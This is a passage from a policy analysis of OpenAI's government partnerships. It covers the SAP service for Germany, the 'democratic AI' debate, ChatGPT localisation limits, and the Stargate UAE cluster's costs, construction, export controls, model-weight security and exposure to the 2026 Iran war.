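The US government's role in the Chile partnership is new. OpenAI announced the partnership with the support of the US Commerce Department's American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. The day before, Commerce had named 33 consortia of American companies for the program. They receive help in marketing to foreign governments but no guaranteed contracts, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. ITHome's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* adds that their applications for export licences and federal finance get priority. The same article reports a new Commerce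 rule that extends licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore. Commerce therefore helps OpenAI sell abroad but can also delay the hardware for a sale.

OpenAI has also signed government agreements that don't appear in its list of partnerships. South Korea became the fourth country to form an AI security partnership with the company, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). In September 2026 Azerbaijan's education ministry signed a three-year memorandum, its second with OpenAI, on teaching tools and teacher training, according to Report's *Azerbaijan's Education Ministry signs MoU with OpenAI* (2026).

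### OpenAI for Germany

In Germany, OpenAI is trying to sell a service to the public sector without asking the state to finance a site. It announced the service with SAP, the country's largest software company, on 24 September 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Public employees would use it for tasks such as managing records and analysing administrative data.

For German government users, OpenAI supplies the models, and an SAP subsidiary, Delos Cloud, provides the cloud service, which runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. SAP plans to expand Delos's German infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and may invest more if demand is high enough. SAP therefore bears the cost of the hardware and the risk that government agencies won't buy, while OpenAI can earn fees without building the infrastructure.

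An agency would presumably pay SAP or Delos, which would pass part of the money to Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies did not give a price, explain how they would divide the revenue, or name a ministry that had agreed to buy. In January 2026 OpenAI still described the service in the future tense.

None of the large sums in the announcement is the value of the partnership. 61 companies and investors, including SAP, have pledged to invest €631 billion in Germany, and SAP itself plans to spend more than €20 billion on the country's digital sovereignty. The planned 4,000 GPUs are a better guide to the size of the service. G42's November 2025 approval was for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, though the comparison is rough because SAP and OpenAI did not name their chip model.

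German agencies would get a local supplier subject to German law, and their data would stay in the country. But the agencies would still depend on an American model running on American cloud technology. An export order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could cut German civil servants off from OpenAI's newest models. The Financial Times column warned that Washington might use access to technology as a weapon against partner countries.

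### "Democratic AI" and its critics

OpenAI presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defines as AI that protects and incorporates democratic principles. It gives three examples: people are free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments do not use it to amass control, and companies compete in a free market. All three concern how people and governments use AI, and a government can sign up without having been elected.

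OpenAI has used the term in other ways too. Its security paper for the programme lists a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles, which makes the supplier's nationality part of the term's meaning. McKay reports that OpenAI, in advice to the White House on export controls, counted "the entire world" as democratically aligned, apart from China and its "few allies".

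The UAE was the first foreign partner. Hereditary rulers govern its seven emirates, and no national election decides who runs the country. The Preamble reports that the state already uses facial recognition and tools for monitoring critics and activists. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the outlet that serving a government is different from serving its people. She argued that supplying AI to a state that does not protect free expression helps it consolidate its control over civil and political rights.

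OpenAI responds that countries will otherwise build on Chinese technology. Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. Lehane (2025) also urged the United States and its allies to use foreign interest in AI infrastructure to encourage adoption of AI built on democratic principles.

Lehane is right that there is a Chinese alternative. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that rivalled American systems and followed Beijing's censorship rules. American pressure can also change a state's choice of supplier, as it did when G42 gave up its Chinese hardware. But Lehane's argument about who supplies the AI doesn't address OpenAI's definition, which is about what governments do with it. A ministry could use an American or a Chinese model to monitor its critics, unless the supplier forbids this and checks. A deal with OpenAI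 also doesn't keep Chinese models out of a country, because anyone can download DeepSeek's.

The critics' case also has weaknesses, since the UAE is the only one of the fifteen countries in the table without an elected national government. The education agreements fit OpenAI's language less well, because they include Jordan, where the king appoints the prime minister, and Azerbaijan, where one family has held the presidency since 1993.

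We also can't infer much about what OpenAI's models do in the UAE from its system of government. The Preamble describes existing surveillance but reports no case in which the state used OpenAI's technology for it. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes one fairly mundane use, a pilot in which OpenAI's models help officials at Abu Dhabi's food safety authority check food imports against regulations, with the officials making the final decision.

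Evidence of how the technology is used would settle more than either side's labels. Contracts would have to ban its use for surveillance and repression, and an independent party would need enough access to check compliance. OpenAI has published rules against such uses, but neither the programme's launch announcement nor the company's later localisation policy names an outside inspector.

### What a government may ask OpenAI to change

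The original announcement promised a version of ChatGPT suited to each country's needs but left open how far a government could alter it. OpenAI set limits nine months later in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). A partner may ask for local languages and accents, compliance with local law, and answers that reflect its culture and values. The only pilot the policy names is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students, which incorporates the country's curricula and teaching methods.

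The limits come from the Model Spec, a public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. In every deployment, OpenAI says it will not allow its models to

- enable severe harms, such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance
- exclude or manipulate people in a targeted way or on a large scale
- undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

OpenAI also commits to protecting users' privacy. For ChatGPT and other products it provides directly to consumers, it promises that local versions may change the wording or tone, but not the facts or the balance between them. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT will also mark anything added.

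These rules let ChatGPT censor an answer only if it tells the user. If a country bans criticism of its ruler and a user asks why some people oppose him, ChatGPT could leave out the criticism as long as it said that local law required the omission. It could not answer as though the ruler had no critics. OpenAI's promises still conflict, because leaving out the criticism changes the balance of facts even if the user is told.

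The promise to mark omissions is also narrower than the red lines. It covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, whereas a ministry could build its own service on OpenAI's models. Many of the programme's projects could take that form, including the custom applications planned for German agencies. OpenAI would still forbid using these services for persecution or mass surveillance, but it has not clearly promised that citizens would see a notice when a service withholds something.

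The closest thing to a reported test of the policy comes from the UAE. The Preamble reports that executives on the Stargate project described building large Arabic-language data sets that exclude "culturally or religiously sensitive" material, to produce content suitable for public-sector organisations. The article does not name the executives, and it appeared before OpenAI published the policy. It also describes plans for data and gives no examples of censored answers, so it does not establish a breach. It does show a gap in the rules, because ChatGPT can tell a user that a law has blocked part of an answer, but a model can't reliably flag material that its developers removed before training.

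Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, asked in the same article how human rights could be protected against government demands. OpenAI has since partly answered her by stating what it will refuse, but the policy gives no example of a refusal, and OpenAI alone decides which requests it covers. The government making the request may be a customer, an investor or the host of a data centre, and the UAE is all three.

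## Stargate UAE: who builds it, who pays and who uses it

The companies behind Stargate UAE, the first project under OpenAI for Countries, have published a lot about its construction but very little about their contracts. Who owns the chips, what the site costs and what OpenAI will pay must therefore be partly inferred.

### The campus and the cluster

Press reports often confuse Stargate UAE with the UAE-US AI Campus. The campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres, which the two countries' presidents unveiled on 15 May 2025. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. OpenAI and its partners announced the cluster a week later and planned to open the first 200 megawatts (a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the campus) in 2026.

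The campus is meant to have other tenants besides OpenAI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing there is reserved for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. In October 2025 G42 was in talks with other hyperscalers about the remaining 4 gigawatts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. A year later, everything beyond Stargate UAE was still only planned, according to an opinion article in The National.

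This confusion appears in published capacity figures. Cabral's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* gives Stargate UAE a capacity of 5 gigawatts, which is the figure for the whole campus. In June 2026 officials described the campus's first phase as 500 megawatts, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives the same figure. Neither source explains why this differs from the original 200 megawatts. The larger figure might include buildings for other tenants. In September Reuters was still reporting 200 megawatts for the first part of Stargate UAE.

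### What each partner does

SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) names G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. G42 leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centres, which has 73% of the UAE's data-centre market, develops the site. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster, with Nvidia supplying the chips and Cisco the networking. The role of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is not clearly stated.

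This puts an Emirati company in charge of the buildings and American companies in charge of the computing. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said at the campus's unveiling that American companies would operate its data centres and offer cloud services they manage themselves.

The cluster should also have Emirati users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said it would let every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE connect its data to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population. Both statements suggest the site is for running models for customers in the region. OpenAI could also train models there, but it has not announced plans to.

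### From 200 megawatts to 100,000 chips

The partners said that the first phase would use Nvidia's GB300 systems but did not say how many. The usual figure of 100,000 chips comes from TrendForce, a market research firm, whose estimate appears in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). A GB300 system holds 72 chips and draws about 140 kilowatts, so the calculation is:

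- 200 megawatts is 200,000 kilowatts.
- 200,000 ÷ 140 is about 1,430 systems.
- 1,430 × 72 is about 103,000 chips.

TrendForce rounds these to 1,400 systems and 100,000 chips. The calculation assumes that all 200 megawatts goes to computing equipment. Cooling and other building systems add about 18% to the power that computing uses in an efficient new building in the UAE, according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a republished press release. If the 200 megawatts has to cover those systems as well, about 169 megawatts is left for computing, enough for roughly 87,000 chips.

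Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page in the research institute's directory of large data centres, treats the 200 megawatts as power for computing alone. It estimates that the first phase will match the computing capacity of 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, or about 2.5 H100s for each of the 100,000 chips. For the full gigawatt, it projects the equivalent of just over 2 million H100s. That is eight times the computing capacity for five times the power, which implies that the later buildings will use newer, more efficient chips.

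The export licence that G42 received in November 2025 covered up to 35,000 GB300s, which would not have filled even the first phase. Those chips would draw about 68 megawatts if Commerce counted chips as TrendForce does. G42 had to equip the rest by waiting for the July 2026 exemption or relying on chips that another partner was allowed to import.

### Who owns the chips and who pays

Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It also notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire advanced chips, so Oracle could own some of them. The UAE Embassy describes Emirati companies and funds as the buyers of American chips, which is consistent with G42 owning the chips at this site but does not confirm it. Ownership matters because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, and the owner bears that loss unless a customer has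 agreed to pay regardless.

G42 is also the only partner whose investment amount for the site has been reported. A source told Axios that new Emirati investments through G42 could total $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion spent in the Gulf and a similar amount in the United States (*OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi*, 2025). The amounts that Oracle, SoftBank or outside lenders will add are not public.

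Khazna has borrowed $2.62 billion for ten years from two Abu Dhabi banks, according to EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.62 bn in debt*. The loan is for expansion in the UAE and abroad, including new sites in Abu Dhabi, but the report doesn't link it to Stargate UAE.

Emirati state companies are paying for power stations too. Two of them, Taqa and Ewec, are building a $980 million, 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically to supply data centres, according to The National. Ewec is also a partner in a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver a steady gigawatt from 2027. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres used in 2025. The published costs of the cluster probably exclude these power stations, which will also serve other customers.

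OpenAI's own obligation is the largest gap in the record. Its announcement gives no price, and the partners have not disclosed:

- how many megawatts OpenAI has agreed to buy, and for how many years
- whether it must pay for capacity it doesn't use
- how much of the cluster Emirati agencies and companies will get.

The announcement therefore leaves open whether OpenAI or G42 bears the loss if demand for OpenAI's models falls short.

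Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. To recover this over five years, the owner would have to charge about $1.5 billion a year, before electricity, interest and profit. Even if OpenAI rented the whole first phase, those charges would be less than 1% of the $856 billion it expects to spend on compute by the end of 2030.

### What the published costs cover

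Estimates of the cost run from about $10 billion to almost $38 billion, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion to $10 billion | Axios' source, May 2025 | G42's expected investment in the Gulf |
| Up to $10 billion | IT Business Net, November 2026 | Described as the whole 1-gigawatt cluster |
| Up to $20 billion | Axios' source, May 2025 | G42's expected investment in the Gulf and the United States |
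| More than $30 billion | The UAE's AI minister, January 2026 | Described as the campus |
| $30 billion | Reuters, September 2026 | The 1-gigawatt cluster |
| $37.9 billion | Epoch AI, November 2026 | The 1-gigawatt cluster, as an estimate of capital cost |

The $10 billion figure for the whole cluster is the least credible. IT Business Net attributes it to the partners, but IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that OpenAI and G42 disclosed no cost when they announced the project. It adds that similar projects in the United States cost well over $10 billion. The figure probably referred at first to G42's share of the spending in the Gulf and was later reported as the cost of the entire cluster.

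A similar mix-up may explain a reported cost increase. Cabral compares the minister's $30 billion figure with an initial forecast in the $20 billion range and concludes that the estimate has risen by 50%. If that forecast was the one Axios reported, it covered only G42's investment, about half of which was for the United States, so the comparison does not show whether construction has become more expensive.

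The minister, Omar Al Olama, said that a campus "larger than Monaco" would cost more than $30 billion. At Epoch AI's rate, 5 gigawatts with chips would cost about $190 billion, so his figure can't cover the fully equipped campus. It fits the 1-gigawatt cluster much better, and *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, uses the $30 billion figure for that cluster.

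A reasonable cost estimate for the finished cluster is therefore $30 billion to $38 billion, with perhaps $6 billion to $8 billion of that for the first 200 megawatts. G42's reported $8 billion to $10 billion in the Gulf would cover the first phase but no more than a third of the whole cluster. The remaining $20 billion or more could come from further Emirati funding, bank loans secured on a tenant's promise to pay, or Oracle, if it buys chips itself.

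### Emirati money for American data centres

The UAE's promise to help build data centres in the United States, part of its deal for American chips, has at least two published versions.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Axios instead reports a promise to put an extra dollar into American AI infrastructure for every dollar the UAE invests in Stargate UAE and the wider campus. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* attributes the dollar-for-dollar promise to OpenAI's press release, but OpenAI's published announcement mentions only "dual investments" and gives no amount or ratio.

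The two versions could lead to very different payments. Under the dollar version, G42's $8 billion to $10 billion investment in the Gulf would require a similar investment in the United States, which matches the split Axios' source described. Under the White House version, a full 5-gigawatt campus would require 5 gigawatts of American data centres, worth around $190 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The UAE might pay less than that, because the White House does not explain whether a small stake in a large American site would count as financing the whole site. The obligation also grows only as the UAE builds at home.

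The White House describes the AI agreement as supporting the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had already promised to invest in the United States over ten years, so the data centres may count towards that total rather than add to it.

OpenAI benefits if the money goes into the American Stargate venture, which plans to spend up to $500 billion on data centres by 2029. TechSpot reported that MGX had committed $7 billion to the venture, the same as Oracle, and that OpenAI and SoftBank would each hold 40%. Emirati investment in it helps pay for computing capacity that OpenAI needs, though OpenAI may still have to pay to use that capacity. Because the data centres are in the United States, their chips need no export licence.

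Even if all of G42's $10 billion went to Stargate on top of MGX's $7 billion, the two would cover only 3.4% of the venture's planned $500 billion. The UAE could instead meet its promise by financing data centres for OpenAI's competitors, since neither version requires it to put all of the money into Stargate. The governments and companies do not appear to have published how much the UAE has paid under the agreement so far.

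### Did every resident get ChatGPT Plus?

OpenAI said in its announcement that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", letting people across the country use the company's technology. It did not offer free ChatGPT Plus there, but a claim spread afterwards that everyone living in the UAE would get it for free.

The wording about enabling ChatGPT nationwide is vague and may be where the claim of free subscriptions came from, but that claim should be treated as unsupported. People in the UAE could already use the free version of ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell what enabling it nationwide would add, but access to ChatGPT does not imply a free subscription to the paid version. At $20 a month each, subscriptions for the country's roughly 11 million residents would retail for about $2.6 billion a year, and the announcement does not mention a discount, a budget or anyone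 who would pay. Malta's later agreement did specify who could have a free subscription and for how long.

### Construction from May 2025 to December 2026

The Commerce Department announced the groundbreaking for the first gigawatt on 15 May 2025. Epoch AI, which tracks the site from satellite images and company statements, dates the clearing of land for the first two buildings to 9 June.

By mid-October Khazna had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and received its first mechanical systems, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress*. G42 still promised the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and the whole gigawatt within three years. But Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said the company would spend the next 18 to 24 months building out the "first operational campus", which runs into 2027. He may have meant more than the first 200 megawatts.

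A satellite image from 16 November 2025 shows two partly built structures and no clear sign of work on others. The next month Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, gave the most specific deadline so far, saying the first phase would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026. He also said more than 5,000 people were working on it, according to Kamel, in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

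The contractor ALEC told the Dubai stock market in February 2026 that the structures were up and that mechanical, electrical and plumbing work was well under way (Zawya, *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*). This is better evidence than most of the record, because a listed company can face penalties for misleading its investors. The statements from G42, an owner, and Mubadala, one of G42's backers, are weaker evidence because both were promoting the project.

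Work seems to have continued through the war with Iran, which began that month. An executive at a state-owned AI company said that work never stopped, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. In May, Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, announced that a first batch of advanced chips had reached the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). Those chips may not have gone to the Stargate site, since Microsoft and others were also importing chips.

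The third quarter passed without a reported opening. On 11 September The Straits Times still gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts, and G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. In October El Colombiano said the first phase was almost finished, while the article in The National called its progress unclear. In mid-November, Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* said Stargate UAE was still under construction.

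Epoch AI also listed the site as under construction on 23 November, with no power in use, and projected that both buildings would be operating by 1 December. The latest satellite image on the page was a year old, so neither entry is a recent observation. Epoch AI based its projection partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late.

It is therefore unclear whether the first phase was running in December 2026. The reports from October and November fit a site close to completion better than one already in service. Even after the buildings are finished, the operators must install and test the chips before OpenAI can use them.

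The other 800 megawatts are much further off. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, while G42's target is about October 2028. Epoch AI's estimate depends on work starting on eight more buildings soon after November 2025, but there is no public evidence that it did. Emirati officials have since begun to reconsider the layout of the wider campus because of the war, though Reuters' sources expected Stargate UAE itself to go ahead with added protection.

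## Protecting chips, model weights and buildings in the Gulf

The war with Iran made physical attack the most visible danger to data centres in the UAE. Washington's conditions for selling chips there were mainly meant to stop buyers from shipping the hardware to China or letting Chinese companies use it remotely. A lab also has to protect its model weights, which a thief can copy without removing any hardware, and it needs continued permission from two governments to run the site.

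### Chips resold to China

A buyer in the UAE could sell chips to a broker, who would ship them to China under false papers. Such smuggling is harder at a site like Stargate UAE than at a small one. The chips sit in large liquid-cooled cabinets, so removing thousands of them would leave gaps an inspector could see and lower the site's power use. Small orders by little-known companies are harder to track.

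The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities against smuggling networks, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). The officer can't count the chips in every building, so enforcement also relies on records from G42 and its suppliers.

No diversion from a G42 data centre is publicly known. In November 2026, Commerce added chip licence requirements for five countries, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the UAE was not among them, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The UAE's absence from the list shows how much Washington currently trusts it, but the wartime alliance contributed to that trust, so its absence is not a substitute for an audit.

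The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, The Straits Times reported, but it still has financial ties to China. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the Abu Dhabi state funds Mubadala and ADIA still invest there.

### Chinese customers using the chips remotely

A Chinese company can use a chip in Abu Dhabi without owning it by renting it over the internet, perhaps through a reseller in another country. The US Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

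A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. It requires a licence when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The rule applies worldwide, so it also covers chips that G42 can now import without a licence. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips.

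Chinese companies could use up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" before anyone needed a licence. This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

The rule also covers some obvious ways round it:

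- Linked data centres count as one, and so does computing that a middleman uses to train or supply models for a barred company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
- Chips already installed abroad come under the rule if their owner starts using them for barred customers, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes.
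- Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are barred companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A customer could still lie about its ownership or rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale suggests that Commerce may have doubted whether existing law was enough, because it had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so it's too early to judge how well the rule works.

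### Theft of model weights

Outsiders could steal the model weights over the network, through a supplier's software, or by bribing someone with access. An employee could also copy them without outside help. The thief would have a working model without paying to develop it, and could remove its safeguards. No such theft from an Emirati site is publicly known, but this is weak evidence of safety, because copying leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice.

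In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, mostly at the American research institute RAND, defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state cyber agencies |
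| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the full report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. At the top security level, SL5, the attackers have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public research, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to write detailed data-centre requirements for that level. China's intelligence services, for example, have both the skill and a motive to steal an American lab's newest model. A site that holds such a model therefore needs at least SL4, and SL5 if a state makes stealing it a priority.

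A lab can lower the risk of its model weights being stolen by keeping few copies and giving few people access to them. It can also keep the weights encrypted while the model is running, so that they are readable only inside a protected part of the chip. The lab can also limit how fast data leaves the site. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Copying them takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the lab much more time to notice. A busy site can't set the limit very low, however, because it has to send answers to its users.

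### OpenAI's security paper

OpenAI published a short paper on security for OpenAI for Countries. One of the paper's guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

| Commitment | What OpenAI promises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model security | Encryption, security built into the hardware and checks on every request, with stronger protection for more capable models | Which attackers these measures should stop |
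| Control of personnel | Nobody gets access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval | Who may enter the building or handle the machines |
| Review before deployment | A risk evaluation each time it deploys a new model, since some models may be too dangerous for some locations | Which locations it would rule out, and for which models |

OpenAI lists threats including insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and advanced cyberattacks, all of which any site aiming for SL3 or higher has to deal with. But OpenAI does not commit to any of RAND's levels, so its paper could describe a site that stops a criminal gang or one that stops a major intelligence service. The paper also names no outside auditor. To find out how secure Stargate UAE will be, a government or customer would have to ask for the detailed plans.

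The commitment on personnel is the firmest of the three, but it will be hard to keep in a building someone else owns. Technicians from Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, may need to work near the machines even if they never log in to them. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that protection must extend to substations, cable routes and every vendor with remote access to a data centre's systems.

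The review before deployment matters most for protecting the weights, because it could keep a dangerous model out of a country altogether. But OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes, and it does not promise to publish the result. It will face some commercial pressure to approve its newest models for the UAE, where it has paying customers and investors.

### Are frontier weights in the UAE?

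Frontier weights may already be stored in the UAE, but no lab has publicly confirmed it. OpenAI's security paper does not say where the company keeps its weights.

Copies of some OpenAI and Anthropic model weights are probably in the UAE, because Microsoft offers both companies' models from its data centres there and chips can't run a model without loading its weights. It is unclear whether these include either company's most capable model. Stargate UAE was probably not yet in service in December 2026, but if OpenAI serves its closed models from the site as planned, it will have to put their weights there, at least in encrypted form.

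American law does not clearly prevent labs from exporting model weights to the Gulf. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have required licences to export some weights, but the Commerce Department never enforced it. A November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Commerce could still stop a particular transfer with an order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

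### Running a model abroad and training one there

To run a finished model, a site needs the weights and the software that serves users. Training a model also requires the training code and data, and it produces unfinished versions of the weights. The lab's engineers have to watch the training run and fix problems, so more of the lab's knowledge passes through the site or the systems connected to it.

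Much of that knowledge consists of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Unlike weights, they can't be locked away as one file, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. A thief can use stolen training methods to build the next model, so they can remain useful after newer models have overtaken a stolen one.

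Tampering is also more serious during training, when an insider who secretly alters the model could affect all of its users. An altered copy at an Emirati site would affect only the people it serves, and the lab could compare it with the original.

Running a model is in some respects riskier than training one. The site must stay connected to the public, which gives attackers more ways in, and it handles users' questions and documents. The weights also have to stay there for as long as the service runs. A training site can be more isolated, and the lab can move the weights out when training ends.

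On balance, there is a stronger case for keeping frontier training in the United States than for keeping all use of the models there. A lab can hold back its best model when it sends finished models abroad, but to train its best model abroad, it has to take its most valuable methods there. OpenAI's announced plans for Stargate UAE are consistent with this.

### Orders from the host state

The UAE could order G42 to let officials into a data centre on its territory, or demand users' data from the companies that operate the computers, so it would not have to hack the site. The state might want the model weights, but records of what its critics ask ChatGPT would be easier to use.

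Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Encryption can prevent this if OpenAI keeps the keys outside the country and the protected part of the chip works as intended. Someone with prolonged physical access to the hardware has a better chance of defeating these protections. Encryption also doesn't help if a local operator has the keys and must obey a local order.

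A treaty can add legal protection. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. The UAE has explored similar "digital embassies" to protect its own data abroad. OpenAI and its partners have announced no comparable protection for Stargate UAE. The main restraints on the UAE there are the American operators and the threat of losing access to chips. These would probably deter it from openly seizing model weights, but are less likely to stop it from quietly requesting one person's data, since Washington might never learn of the request and might not punish an ally over it.

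### Losing permission to operate

The UAE could also cut off power or tell G42 to end OpenAI's use of the site, perhaps in a dispute with Washington or over a request that OpenAI had refused. But it would then lose its own access to the models and put future chip deliveries at risk.

Washington has withdrawn permission at short notice before, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June, and it may do so again. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) says that President Trump threatened in November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres overseas. It also predicts more scrutiny once Democrats take control of Congress in January. G42's exemption from chip licences is also temporary.

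The practical protection is spare capacity in another country. A company with data centres around the world can move its users to another site fairly easily, as Marks points out, but a state that runs its public services from one site can't. OpenAI could probably absorb the loss of a 200-megawatt first phase. A ministry that had rebuilt its work around a locally hosted model would be worse off, especially if the law required its data to stay in the country.

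### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. In response, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

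AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centres, so that customers can keep a copy of their data in a second zone if the first one fails. This protects against ordinary accidents, which rarely hit several zones together. In Bahrain, the war disrupted a second zone in April and took the whole region offline. AWS said in September that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones. Customers lost any data they had kept only in those places. Most had already moved, partly because AWS began advising them to leave Bahrain after the first strike, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

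Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American software company Salesforce, said the company had lost both of its UAE data centres (Stan, 2026, *UAE minister*). Both ran through Amazon, so they may be the same two sites rather than additional losses. Benioff dates their destruction to the first day of the war, slightly earlier than AWS does.

OpenAI would not lose a model if a missile destroyed an Emirati site, since it could load another copy elsewhere. But a government could lose data stored there. One attraction of OpenAI for Countries is that a government's data can stay in its own country, but the customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept it in only one place.

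Iran chose its targets partly by who owned them. Its Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon in Bahrain because the company had helped provide intelligence to the American military. In March they named 17 American companies and G42 as potential targets, according to UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on data centers and cables*.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." According to The Straits Times, two people confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war. Reports of the war describe no hit on Stargate UAE, but even a missile or drone aimed at the base could miss and hit the data centre.

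On 11 September Reuters reported, citing four of its six sources, that the 5-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling systems, and underground halls, and storing the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a decision. Stargate UAE, the first phase, would go ahead with some added protection.

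G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details against the security standards expected of critical infrastructure. It neither confirmed nor denied the new layout. OpenAI said it was making good progress on infrastructure. Four days later, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the country would change its requirements for data centres and stop promoting their locations.

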